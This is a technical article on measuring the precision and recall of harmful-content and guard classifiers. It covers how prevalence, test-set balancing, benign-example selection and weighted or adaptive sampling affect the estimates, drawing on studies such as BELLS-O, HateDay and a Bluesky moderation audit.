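If the prevalence is known to be 1%, 145 harmful and 9,900 benign examples are enough to estimate the self-harm classifier's precision to within about five percentage points. Increasing the harmful examples to 1,000 would hardly narrow that margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. The earlier figure of 20,300 random posts for the same margin is larger because the prevalence also has to be estimated from the random sample. With WildGuardTest's 945 benign prompts, the relative standard error of the false positive rate would be 32%, and with the 300 in BELLS-O it would be 57%.

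Some researchers discard benign examples so that the test set has the same prevalence as real traffic, which makes the scores less reliable. Brabec and colleagues tried this with an image classifier that looked for agamas, a kind of lizard, in a set where one image in 1,000 showed one. To get the precision-recall curve at a prevalence of 1%, they discarded about nine in ten of the images without agamas, and repeated this 30 times with different random selections. The curves varied considerably, although each was based on 5,000 images. They advise keeping every example and using the formula to convert the results to the new prevalence.

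### Labelling only the flagged posts

A developer can estimate the false positive rate without labelling all 9,900 benign posts. They can run the classifier on 10,000 random posts and have annotators check only the ones it flags, which for the self-harm classifier is about 189. About 99 of those would be false positives. Since roughly 99% of random posts are benign, the false positive rate is about 99 divided by 9,900, or 1%, and a small error in the benign total would barely change it.

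The method can't measure recall, because nobody checks the unflagged posts. It also costs more with several classifiers, since annotators have to check every post that any of them flags. But it lets any company with access to its own traffic afford a large benign sample. Outside researchers usually lack this access and pay for each benign example.

Checking the examples a classifier flags matters even when they already have labels. Harmful posts that annotators mislabel as benign have little effect on measured recall, but they can greatly inflate a low false positive rate. Suppose one in 1,000 "benign" examples is really harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 0.90 and an actual false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier correctly flags most of the mislabelled posts, but each counts as a false positive, so the measured rate nearly doubles to 0.19%.

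### No false alarms on 300 benign prompts

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest detection rate on BELLS-O's input set. In strict mode, it caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 benign ones. Its measured precision is therefore 100%, and converting it to any other prevalence would not change it, because rescaling zero false positives still gives zero.

By the rule of three, finding no false positives in 300 benign examples is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 1%. At a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 95%, a rate of 1% would give a precision of 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099), or about 49%. The share of the filter's flags that are wrong could therefore be anywhere from zero to about half. Waibl and colleagues use the two-sided Wilson interval, which has an upper limit of 1.3% and would allow precision to be as low as about 42%. At a prevalence of 0.04%, a false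 positive rate of 1% would leave precision below 4%.

The same problem affects most of the systems they tested. Of the 24 on the input set, 16 averaged no more than one false alarm in 300 prompts, and six of those had none. The interval for one false alarm runs from 0.1% to 1.9%, so it overlaps almost entirely with the interval for none. The set clearly shows that Lakera Guard, a commercial filter that flagged 20.3% of the benign prompts, has a much higher false positive rate than these 16. It can't show which of the 16 has the lowest rate, although differences in that rate would largely determine their precision at low prevalence.

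To show that precision is above 90% at a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 95%, a developer has to show that the false positive rate is below about 0.11%. That takes about 2,800 benign examples with no false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it takes about 28,000.

Running the test again on the same prompts adds little information. Waibl and colleagues ran nearly every system five times, and the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was at most 0.74 percentage points. A prompt that a filter handles correctly once will nearly always get the same verdict again, so five runs carry about as much information as one. If the 1,500 verdicts on benign prompts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the false positive rate at 0.2% for a system that flagged none of them, and the lowest plausible precision at a prevalence of 1% would rise from 49% to 83%. Repetition shows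 whether a classifier is consistent, but it can't show how the classifier would treat benign prompts outside the set. Waibl and colleagues also say that a tighter limit would take more benign prompts.

Variations on one prompt have the same weakness. All the benign prompts in the BET jailbreak set are built around a single sentence, and Waibl and colleagues give no confidence interval for the false positive rate on these prompts.

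### Hard benign examples and ordinary traffic

The false positive rate also depends on which benign examples the test uses. The 300 in BELLS-O are everyday requests that Waibl and colleagues chose to be clearly harmless, and they expect borderline prompts to produce more false alarms. Their jailbreak tests give an idea of how large the difference can be. These include harmless requests inside the kind of wrapper that attackers use, which they label benign because the request itself does no harm. Ten systems took both tests, and all ten had a higher false positive rate on the wrapped requests. Three of them are shown here:

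| System | False positive rate, everyday requests | False positive rate, harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 15.9% |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | 1.7% | 29.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 20.3% | 81.9% |

The false positive rate a company would see in use is the average of the rates for each kind of benign post, weighted by how common each kind is, so neither column gives it directly. Suppose the self-harm classifier flags 0.6% of ordinary benign posts and 20% of hard ones, such as song lyrics about suicide or messages from people who have recovered. If 2% of benign traffic is hard, the overall rate is about 1%.

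At a prevalence of 1%, the true precision is 48%. A test set with only ordinary benign posts would give a false positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 60%. A test set in which half the benign posts were hard would give a false positive rate of 10.3% and a precision of 8%. Adding more examples in the same proportions would narrow the confidence intervals around these estimates without correcting them.

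Hard benign examples are still worth collecting, because a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain only about 200 of them, and it is especially important that a self-harm filter not silence people who talk about their recovery. They should go in a separate set with its own false positive rate. The rate used in the precision formula should come from a random sample of real traffic. BELLS-O has no such sample, so its false positive rates are better suited to comparing systems than to predicting how many false alarms any of them will raise in use.

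## What balancing a test set does to the reported results

Balancing a test set across harm categories makes the results for rare categories much more reliable, but it also changes the overall score. Because rare harms are hard to find, builders often fill the small categories with examples that are easier to catch than those that occur in real use.

### The case for equal categories

Xie and colleagues designed SORRY-Bench to cover every harm category equally. In the ten earlier datasets they sorted, many of the prompts were about system intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, while few were about self-harm, crimes against animals or leaks of personal information. They argue that a failure in a category with few prompts can have consequences just as severe, so a benchmark should give all categories equal coverage. Narrow, equal categories also let people ignore the ones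 they don't care about. A company that is happy for its chatbot to give legal advice can drop that category and still have ten prompts in each of the others.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the social network Bluesky, shows how much a rare category can gain from balancing. The researchers collected over ten million labels that Bluesky's moderation system applied to posts in 2025, then checked 1,000 of the labelled posts, spread evenly over nine harm labels. Two researchers judged whether each post was safe, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a label as correct if the post was unsafe in any way, even if a different label would have fitted better.

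The table compares their sample with what 1,000 random posts carrying these labels would contain on average:

| Label | Expected in 1,000 random labelled posts | In the audit's sample | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 709 | 111 | 1.000 |
| Sexual | 216 | 111 | 0.856 |
| Nudity | 26 | 111 | 0.937 |
| Rude | 21 | 112 | 0.509 |
| Sexual-figurative (art) | 13 | 111 | 0.955 |
| Graphic media | 9 | 111 | 0.802 |
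| Intolerant | 4 | 111 | 0.667 |
| Threat | 1 | 111 | 0.892 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 111 | 0.919 |

A random sample would have contained about one self-harm post, too few to estimate the label's precision. With 111 posts, the Wilson interval for that precision runs from 85% to 96%. The porn label has about 600 fewer posts than it would in a random sample, but this matters little because all 111 labels were correct, which still puts its precision above 97%.

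Moving 100 examples from a category of 700 to a category of one barely widens the confidence interval for recall in the larger category and greatly narrows it in the smaller one. If recall is about the same in every category, making the categories equal in size keeps the widest interval as narrow as possible.

### The overall score of an artificial mix

Singh and colleagues report an overall precision of 0.837 on a sample that gives each label the same weight. In practice, about 71% of Bluesky's labels are for porn, where precision was perfect, and only 2% are for rudeness, where it was about a half. Weighting each label's precision by how often Bluesky applied it gives about 0.95. This is the better estimate of the share of Bluesky's labelled posts that deserve a label, while 0.837 is the average precision across labels.

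The result for rude posts also has a problem that no weighting can fix. Nearly all of them were replies, and the annotators saw them without the rest of the conversation. Across the whole sample, precision was 0.909 for posts that started a conversation and 0.715 for replies.

SORRY-Bench's overall score has a similar problem. The 56 chatbots that Xie and colleagues tested complied with only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but most freely gave legal advice. A chatbot's overall compliance rate therefore depends on giving legal advice the same weight as sexual crimes, and on how finely the builder divides the categories. If SORRY-Bench split legal advice into tax, family and criminal law, most of the same chatbots would look less safe.

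Balancing training data, unlike balancing a test set, changes the classifier itself. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained a classifier for Taiwanese prompts once on data with 7% unsafe prompts, close to the share in real conversations, and once on a much smaller set that was half unsafe. On the same 665 test prompts, the version trained on the balanced set caught 128 unsafe prompts instead of 125 but raised five false alarms instead of one.

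### How builders find the extra examples

Anyone building a test set with equal categories soon runs out of examples for the rare ones. After Xie and colleagues removed duplicates and poor prompts from the ten earlier datasets, many categories were still too small, so they wrote new prompts. Only 26 of the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench are identical to earlier ones. Others search for keywords, collect what existing classifiers flag, or generate examples with a language model. All of these methods can change how hard the test is.

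A keyword search finds only harm that contains the keywords. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried to avoid this. They took a large random sample of tweets, scored it with classifiers trained on five earlier datasets, and paid annotators to label a random selection of the tweets that at least one classifier had scored above a threshold. They then tested newly trained models separately on tweets with and without words from a standard list of hate words. These are the results for BERT, a language model from 2018:

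| | Tweets with listed words | Tweets without |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets in the test set | 119 | 15 |
| Recall | 55% | 27% |
| Benign tweets in the test set | 518 | 294 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 4% |

The 27% recall is 4 of 15 harmful tweets, with an interval from 11% to 52%, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But two other models also had lower recall on tweets without listed words. The false positive rates are based on many more examples, and they show that benign tweets containing slurs are much harder to classify than ordinary ones. A keyword search therefore makes the harmful examples easier to classify and the benign examples harder, so it could raise or lower F1.

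Keywords also make the harmful examples more alike. In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) collected Nigerian tweets both with a list of 134 keywords and at random. Of the hateful tweets from the keyword search, 7.5% contained none of the keywords, compared with 93.8% in the random sample. The list therefore matched only about one in sixteen of the hateful tweets that Nigerian users would come across.

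A search can also return many posts by the same people. Rahman and colleagues mention a widely used dataset in which one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets, so its effective sample size for racism is very small.

Collecting posts that classifiers flag has a different weakness: it misses harm that no classifier detects. Singh and colleagues looked for such harm on Bluesky. They found the most similar unlabelled post for each of 336 labelled images, then ran those posts through a reconstruction of Bluesky's automated system, which flagged 47. Annotators checked the other 289 and judged 36 unsafe. In 22 of the 36 cases, the underlying image classifier had given a fairly high score that fell short of Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, it had detected features that Bluesky's rules ignore. A test set made of flagged posts would omit all 36 and therefore overstate recall.

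Chu and colleagues used scores from two moderation services to choose which prompts to show to annotators, and had a language model without the usual safeguards write unsafe variations on harmless prompts. Nearly half of their unsafe examples came from the model. They took the benign examples from prompts with low toxicity scores, which probably left out many of the difficult ones.

Chu and colleagues' classifier, TWGuard, reached an F1 of 0.965 on held-out data from their own collection but only 0.645 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot. ToxicChat has a lower share of unsafe examples (roughly 7%, against about 20% in the TWGuard test set), but this explains almost none of the drop. If recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same, F1 would have fallen only to about 0.96. ToxicChat also differs in language and in its definition of harm, so we can't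 tell from this comparison how much of the drop comes from how Chu and colleagues collected their examples.

### Scores on random tweets

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison between curated test sets and real traffic. It uses random samples of all the tweets posted on one day in September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

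They tested the models available in August 2024. These were Perspective API, a widely used commercial service for detecting toxic language; up to five of the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers for each language or country; and two small general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. They ran the same models on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a suite of short functional tests for known difficulties such as slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself. Average precision, averaged over models and languages, was very different on the three:

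| Test data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| HateCheck functional tests | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | 40% |
| Random tweets (HateDay) | 9.4% |

Even the best model for each language or country did poorly on random tweets. Perspective API had the highest score, 42.9% for India, but scored only 10.1% for English. No model had both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold.

NaijaHate had already found a similar gap in Nigeria. Tonneau and colleagues trained about ten models on tweets found with keywords and by repeatedly labelling the tweets a classifier scored highest. The models' average precision was about 74% on held-out tweets from the same collection and 82% on tweets the models themselves had scored highly. On 29,999 random tweets, it was 21%. The best models reached 83% to 90% on the curated sets and 34% on the random one, so even for them the curated sets overstated performance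 at least twofold.

### How much of the gap comes from prevalence

Neither study recalculated the scores at a common prevalence, so neither separates the effect of rarity from the effect of content that is harder to classify, though a rough separation is still possible.

A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so the three HateDay scores have very different baselines. NaijaHate reports that about 31% of examples in English hate speech datasets are hateful. Most HateCheck examples are hateful. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 421 sentence templates that the English version applies identically to all seven target groups, and 325 of them (77%) are hateful. The other templates include many harmless uses of slurs, so the share for the whole suite is probably nearer 70%.

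One of the open English models in HateDay scored 65.9% on HateCheck and 0.6% on random tweets. Since only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, the model ranked them hardly better than chance. Its HateCheck score looks good only because most of the examples in HateCheck are hateful.

Low prevalence alone could also explain why a good classifier's score drops. Perspective API scored 95.1% on HateCheck in English. Suppose its scores for hateful and benign examples follow two bell curves of equal width that stay the same distance apart as prevalence changes. If 70% to 77% of HateCheck is hateful, the same classifier would have an average precision of only 6% to 11% at a prevalence of 0.4%. Tonneau and colleagues measured 10.1%, plus or minus 3.5 points, which is consistent with this estimate.

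This calculation depends heavily on the shape of the curves at the highest scores, so it can't prove that content made no difference. HateCheck's benign cases are also deliberately tricky, while most random tweets are about everyday topics and are easy to recognise as harmless. Natural traffic can have harder hateful posts and easier benign posts than HateCheck, and the two effects may partly cancel out.

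Recall at a fixed false positive rate is better evidence that content is harder to classify, because it doesn't depend on prevalence. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a follow-up to HateDay, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected labels for 540,000 tweets from the same day, using Twitter's definition of hate speech, and found that 0.29% were hateful on average across languages. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best classifier for each language scored highest.

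If a platform flagged that 3.2%, only about 4.5% of the flagged tweets would be hateful. On a set with equal numbers of hateful and benign tweets, the same threshold would give a precision of about 94%. The difference is entirely due to prevalence. The classifier would miss half of the hateful tweets on either set, so balancing can't explain those misses.

Offensive posts are one reason for the errors. In HateDay, they were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful posts, and they share much of the same vocabulary. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each sample were offensive. Removing them would leave about 34 tweets and multiply precision by roughly 1.5, whereas prevalence changed precision roughly twentyfold in the previous example.

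Different target groups are another reason. Political hate was much more common in HateDay than in academic datasets for two thirds of the languages and countries, and was over-represented among the hateful tweets the models missed. Tonneau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between how closely the academic datasets matched the real targets and how well the best model performed. With only twelve samples, this is suggestive at most. India had a good match and the highest score, but it also had the highest prevalence, which would have raised its average precision anyway.

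NaijaHate reports the clearest failure caused by content. A model trained on American posts had an average precision of 84% on test data from its own dataset, but only 52% on the set of high-scoring Nigerian tweets. Half of those tweets were hateful, so a random ranking would have scored about the same, and rarity can't explain the low score. The model gave very high scores to an ordinary Hausa greeting because one word in the greeting is spelled like an antisemitic slur in English.

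Most of HateDay's fall in average precision probably comes from prevalence, and a developer could have predicted that part by applying the prevalence formula to results from a curated test set. The missed hate and the problems with political targets and unfamiliar dialects are real weaknesses that the formula can't predict.

Newer models may do better than the language models in HateDay, which were small even for 2024. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 without any training examples, and it reached high recall only at very low precision. Several generations of stronger models have come out since then, but even they need an extremely low false positive rate to be precise when 0.29% of tweets are hateful.

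### Too few harmful examples in a random sample

Random samples avoid selection bias but contain very few harmful examples. The 20,000 Kenyan tweets in HateDay include 31 hateful ones, and the 20,000 Indian tweets, the sample with the most hate, include 430. Perspective API's average precision on the Kenyan tweets was 9.1%, plus or minus 6.1 points. Measuring a recall of 0.90 to within five points requires 145 harmful examples. At the Kenyan rate, finding that many would take about 94,000 tweets, each labelled by three annotators.

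The small numbers also make it hard to compare languages. Perspective API scored 10.1% for English, 10.2% for Arabic and 11.1% for Indonesian, with margins of error of 3.5 to 6 points, so HateDay can't show which of the three languages the API handles best. The API's score for French, 37.7%, is far enough above the others to show that it handles French much better.

NaijaHate's random sample has 49 hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues estimate from it that moderators could catch 60% of hateful content by reviewing the top-scoring 1% of tweets. With only 49 examples, that estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The 2026 study used 30,000 random tweets per language, which at the average prevalence contain about 87 hateful ones. The whole project needed 1.6 million labels, yet each of its random samples still has fewer harmful examples, the only ones used to measure recall,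 than a single category of BELLS-O.

The Bluesky audit has the same difficulty. Singh and colleagues drew a second sample of 1,000 random posts to measure recall. Their annotators judged 27 of these harmful, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27. The reported recall is therefore 0.222, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 41%.

That average also combines two very different systems. Bluesky labels sexual and graphic images automatically, usually within seconds, while human moderators apply labels such as "rude" and "intolerant", often days later. The automated system caught 6 of the 10 harmful posts of the kind it covers, which gives an interval for recall of 31% to 83%. None of the other 17 harmful posts had a label, which is unsurprising because moderators mostly see posts that users report. Finding no labels on 17 posts is still consistent with a recall of up to 16%.

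Measuring Bluesky's overall recall to within five points would take about 266 harmful posts, and finding that many would take a random sample of nearly 10,000 posts. Even then, the rarest of the nine labels might have only a few posts each.

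## Oversampling rare categories and correcting with weights

A company that can sample its own traffic can label a larger share of the posts that look suspicious, then weight the results so that they describe ordinary traffic. This greatly reduces the labelling needed to estimate precision or prevalence. It helps estimate recall only if the sample also includes a fair number of the harmful posts that the classifier missed.

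### Weighting by inclusion probability

The inclusion probability of a post, written q here, is the chance that the sampling procedure selects it for labelling. The post's weight is 1/q. A post with a 1-in-50 chance counts as 50 posts when it is selected and as none when it isn't, which averages out to one. Adding up the weights of the labelled true positives, false positives and false negatives therefore gives unbiased estimates of how many of each the whole traffic contains. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Recall and precision follow from the estimated counts:

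weighted recall = weights of harmful posts flagged / weights of all harmful posts

weighted precision = weights of harmful posts flagged / weights of all posts flagged

These ratios can be slightly biased in small samples, even though the counts are not.

The earlier check of Llama Guard for MLCommons needs this correction. If the selection within each group was random, each of the 358 catches stands for about 41 responses and each of the 88 misses for about 808. With these weights, recall falls from 80% to about 17%. Precision stays at 54% because every flagged response has the same weight.

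Precision changes too when the sampling depends on something other than the classifier's own flags. Suppose a second model marks 5,000 of 100,000 posts as suspicious. The developer labels one in 10 of those and one in 50 of the rest, 2,400 posts in total, and runs the self-harm classifier on them. A typical result would be:

| | Suspicious posts (weight 10) | Other posts (weight 50) | Weighted total |
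|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 75 | 3 | 900 |
| False positives | 59 | 8 | 990 |
| False negatives | 5 | 1 | 100 |

Weighted recall is 900/1,000, or 0.90, and weighted precision is 900/1,890, or 0.48. Both are correct for this classifier. Without the weights, recall would be 0.93 and precision 0.54.

The method requires every post to have a known, non-zero chance of selection. A keyword search gives posts without the keywords no chance, so weighting cannot correct for their absence. If moderators pick posts they find interesting, the chances are unknown and nobody can calculate the weights. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) gives a more exact condition, under which only items that can affect the measure need a chance of selection. These are the flagged posts for precision and all the harmful posts for recall. Since nobody knows in advance which posts are harmful,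 in practice every post needs a chance when estimating recall.

### Effective sample size with unequal weights

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of this is Kish's formula, where w is the weight of each example:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

When all the weights are equal, the formula gives the actual number of examples. The sample of 2,400 posts contains 84 self-harm posts, 80 with a weight of 10 and four with a weight of 50. Their effective sample size is 1,000² / (80 × 10² + 4 × 50²), or about 56. A random sample of 2,400 posts would contain about 24 self-harm posts, all with equal weights, so the design still appears to more than double the effective sample size.

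Kish's formula is too optimistic for recall here because it ignores whether the misses fall on heavily or lightly weighted posts. The classifier misses one of the four heavily weighted posts and five of the 80 lightly weighted ones, and the one heavily weighted miss makes up half of the estimated misses. Taking this into account, the 84 posts are worth about 35 equally weighted ones, and the half-width for recall is about 10 points, compared with 12 for the random sample.

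### Two groups per category at Cisco

In their work on labelling rules at Cisco, Berlin and Swanda sampled two groups of conversations for each harm category: 200 that an existing pipeline had flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless. To make the results representative of real conversations, they reweighted them by the category's base rate in production traffic, which was 0.88% for harassment.

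If the 200 suspected positive conversations represent 0.88% of traffic and the 1,000 presumed negatives represent the other 99.12%, each presumed negative has about 22 times the weight of each suspected positive. The design measures how often language models disagree about the labels, so one disagreement on a presumed negative raises the measured disagreement rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

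Some of the reported margins of error are probably too small. Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether the user intended harassment in 0.7 conversations per 1,000, plus or minus 0.3. A margin that narrow suggests that they disagreed on none of the 1,000 presumed negatives. By the rule of three, the true disagreement rate among presumed negatives could still be as high as three per 1,000, but Berlin and Swanda's bootstrap can't capture that uncertainty.

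The same design could measure a classifier's recall, but it would need more confirmed positives. Under the detailed rulebook, as few as 16 of the sampled conversations counted as harassment. Even with equal weights, 16 examples would leave a half-width of about 15 points for a recall of 0.90. The "judged harmless" group may also exclude borderline conversations, which would have had no chance of selection if they were in neither group.

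### Daily sampling at Pinterest

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy, so a violating image that a million people see counts for much more than one that nobody sees. Each day the system draws a sample, and a language model labels it. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

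views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models and affects which items the system samples, but not how it labels them. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sampling favours items with many views and items with high risk scores, respectively. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. With both exponents at 0, all items are equally likely to be selected. With ν at 1 and γ at 0, the chance is proportional to views. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1, then divides by the selection probabilities when it calculates prevalence.

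For the same number of labels, adding the risk score produced 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating items in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues don't publish the prevalence itself, so they used a simulation to show what this does to the confidence interval. It had 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violating, and a budget of 10,000 labels:

| Exponent on risk score (γ) | Violating share of the sample | Effective sample size / labels | Width of interval (γ = 1 set to 1) |
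|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | about 5% | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.01 | 2.9 |

Raising γ, the exponent on the risk score, from 0 to 1 narrows the interval by 46%, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. When γ is 4, a fifth of the sample is violating, but the estimate is worse than with no risk score. Among items with equal views, a score of 0.9 makes selection nine times as likely as a score of 0.1 when γ is 1, but 6,561 times as likely when γ is 4. At the higher exponent, the system rarely draws a violating item with a low score, and when it does, the item gets a very large weight. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violating items.

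Pinterest also tested what happens when the risk score gets worse over time. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence on average, but the interval became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration. Kish's effective sample size barely changed because it doesn't depend on how many violating items the sample contains, so Pinterest tracks the number of violating items as well.

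### Sampling that adapts to the labels

Pinterest fixes its sampling probabilities before anyone labels the day's items, whereas Marchant and Rubinstein update theirs as the labels arrive. They start from the classifier's scores, draw a batch and have it labelled. They then re-estimate which of the remaining items are likely to be positive, and shift the next batch towards those that would most reduce the error in the chosen measure. Each label keeps the weight set when its item was selected.

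They tested it on seven datasets with between 20,000 and 676,267 items. Four involved matching records of the same thing in two databases, such as a product sold by two shops. The others covered insurance claims, card fraud and the sentiment of tweets. The rarest positive class had one example per 3,381 negatives. For each dataset they compared estimates of F1 after 2,000 labels with the true value, and repeated this 1,000 times.

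On one product-matching dataset, where a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two positives, the mean squared error of random sampling was at least ten times that of the adaptive method. Because this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, 2,000 adaptive labels gave about as accurate an estimate as roughly 20,000 random ones. The adaptive method matched or beat the alternatives on all but one of the datasets. It gained little on the tweets, where the classes were balanced, and little over a fixed design when the classifier's scores were already accurate.

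Marchant and Rubinstein also derive the smallest error any such design could reach. For recall, the variance with N labels can't fall below about 4p²(1 − p)²/N, where p is the true recall. At a recall of 0.90, about 50 labels would be enough for a half-width of five points, compared with about 13,830 random posts at a prevalence of 1%. No developer can reach this limit, because it requires knowing in advance which posts are harmful. The ideal design would divide the labels equally between harmful posts that the classifier caught and harmful posts that it missed, although the misses are only a tenth of all harmful posts.

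### When annotators find almost no misses

Finding the misses is the hard part. Suppose a system flags 1% of traffic. Annotators check 200 flagged posts and find that 80% are harmful, so about 0.8% of traffic is both harmful and flagged. They also check 1,000 random unflagged posts. Each harmful post they find there represents about 0.1% of all traffic, which has a large effect on recall:

| Harmful posts found among 1,000 unflagged | Estimated recall | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
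|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 1 | 89% | 37% |
| 2 | 80% | 18% |
| 3 | 73% | 6% |

If one in 1,000 unflagged examples is actually harmful, recall is 89%, but more than a third of such checks would find none of these and give an estimated recall of 100%. By the rule of three, a check that finds none is consistent with recall as low as 73%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe the same problem in medical screening, where doctors mostly biopsy patients with abnormal scans. In their example, 400 of 500 patients have normal scans, and 40 of those 400 have a biopsy. If none of the 40 is found to have the disease, the corrected sensitivity of the scan is 100%. If one, two, three, four or five are, it falls to 87%, 77%, 69%, 63% or 57% respectively.

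Corrected estimates from real studies can also be unstable when there are few false negatives. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single false negative would have reduced it to 70%. A heart disease study with 32 false negatives had a much more stable estimate. Its sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40. The Llama Guard estimate is also fairly stable because it rests on 88 misses. The uncertainty in the miss rate puts recall between about 15% and 20%.

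Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence also estimate recall from separate samples of the retrieved and unretrieved documents. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) points out that this gives people who evaluate their own system a reason to check fewer unretrieved documents, because they are then less likely to find relevant ones that the search missed. The estimate can also be too high on average. In one of his examples, with 100 documents checked from each group, the average estimate was 31% when the true recall was 25%.

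Ordinary intervals for recall are unreliable here. In Webber's simulations of searches like those in legal cases, intervals that treated recall as a simple proportion contained the true value only 70% of the time, and a normal approximation that allowed for the separate samples did so 86% of the time. Webber recommends a Bayesian method that reached 95%. It draws a plausible number of relevant documents for each group, given what the sample contained, and calculates recall from the two numbers. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged posts contains one harmful post, the interval for recall is roughly 63% to 99%.

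Narrowing that to five points either way would take about 15 misses, which means checking nearly 15,000 unflagged posts. A purely random sample would need about 16,700 posts, so sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately saves only about a tenth of the work for recall. (For precision it saves nearly all of it, because 200 flagged posts already give a half-width of about 5.5 points.)

Reducing the number of labels further requires a way to find misses among the unflagged posts. Suppose a second model selects 2% of these posts, and this 2% contains 80% of the misses. Labelling about 1,000 posts from the 2% and 3,700 from the rest would give the same standard error as labelling the 15,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the 3,700, in which annotators would usually find one miss or none.

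### Blind spots in the scores

Developers often oversample posts that the classifier under test scores highly, since they already have its scores. But the harmful posts it misses most badly get low scores, so they are the least likely to enter the sample.

Suppose the self-harm classifier misses 100 of 1,000 self-harm posts and scores them so low that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection. About 90% of samples will contain none of the missed posts, so the estimated recall will be 100%. If a sample contains one, its weight makes it count as 1,000 misses, and the estimated recall drops to about 47%. The estimated number of misses is correct on average, but any single sample will put it at 0, 1,000 or a larger multiple of 1,000.

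One remedy is to reserve part of the budget for a random sample. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest including some random selection when a developer wants to reuse the labels for other measures, and it also guarantees every post a minimum chance of selection. If the developer draws 1,000 posts at random from 100,000, every post has at least a 1-in-100 chance. This improves the estimate, though not enough to make it stable. The probability of finding none of the 100 misses falls from 90% to about 37%, and each miss found counts for at most 100.

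Using scores from a different model also helps, provided it has different blind spots. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AMLworld-Compact*, using simulated bank transfers, a few of which were money laundering. They kept every illicit transfer and sampled the legal ones, favouring those that one type of model scored as suspicious. They then used the sample to evaluate a second type of model. The typical error in F1 was between 0 and 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 when they sampled legal transfers uniformly. The two types of model were closely related and used the same input features, so they probably shared some blind spots. The test also did not measure how well the method finds missed cases, because the researchers already knew which transfers were illicit.

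Sampling by poorly matched scores can be less efficient than random sampling. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) estimated the overall error rates of classifiers on six datasets. With 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score was only 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling. Grouping the cases by a simple measurement and then sampling by score within each group raised this to 1.65 times. The combined method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling on images of handwritten digits, but on another digit dataset it did worse than sampling by score alone. A small pilot that compares the planned design with random sampling is therefore worth the labels it uses.

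### A few heavy examples

Even with good scores, a single heavily weighted example can change the result substantially. In the larger of the two sets that Nitarach and colleagues built, 363 suspicious legal transfers have a weight of one, while the other 2,139 each represent about 474 transfers on average. If a model catches 1,000 illicit transfers and wrongly flags 300 of the suspicious legal ones, its precision is 77%. One more false alarm, on a transfer with a weight of 474, would reduce it to 56%. This is why the confidence intervals for F1 were 27 to 55 points wide on average, even though the estimates were close.

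Evaluators can cap the weights, but this introduces some bias. In the earlier sample of 2,400 posts, reducing the weight of 50 to 20 raises Kish's effective sample size for the self-harm posts from 56 to 81. It also raises recall from 0.90 to 0.92 and precision from 0.48 to 0.52, because posts that the second model didn't find suspicious now count for too little. More labels would not remove this bias. Anyone who caps weights should also report the uncapped result, so readers can see the cap's effect.

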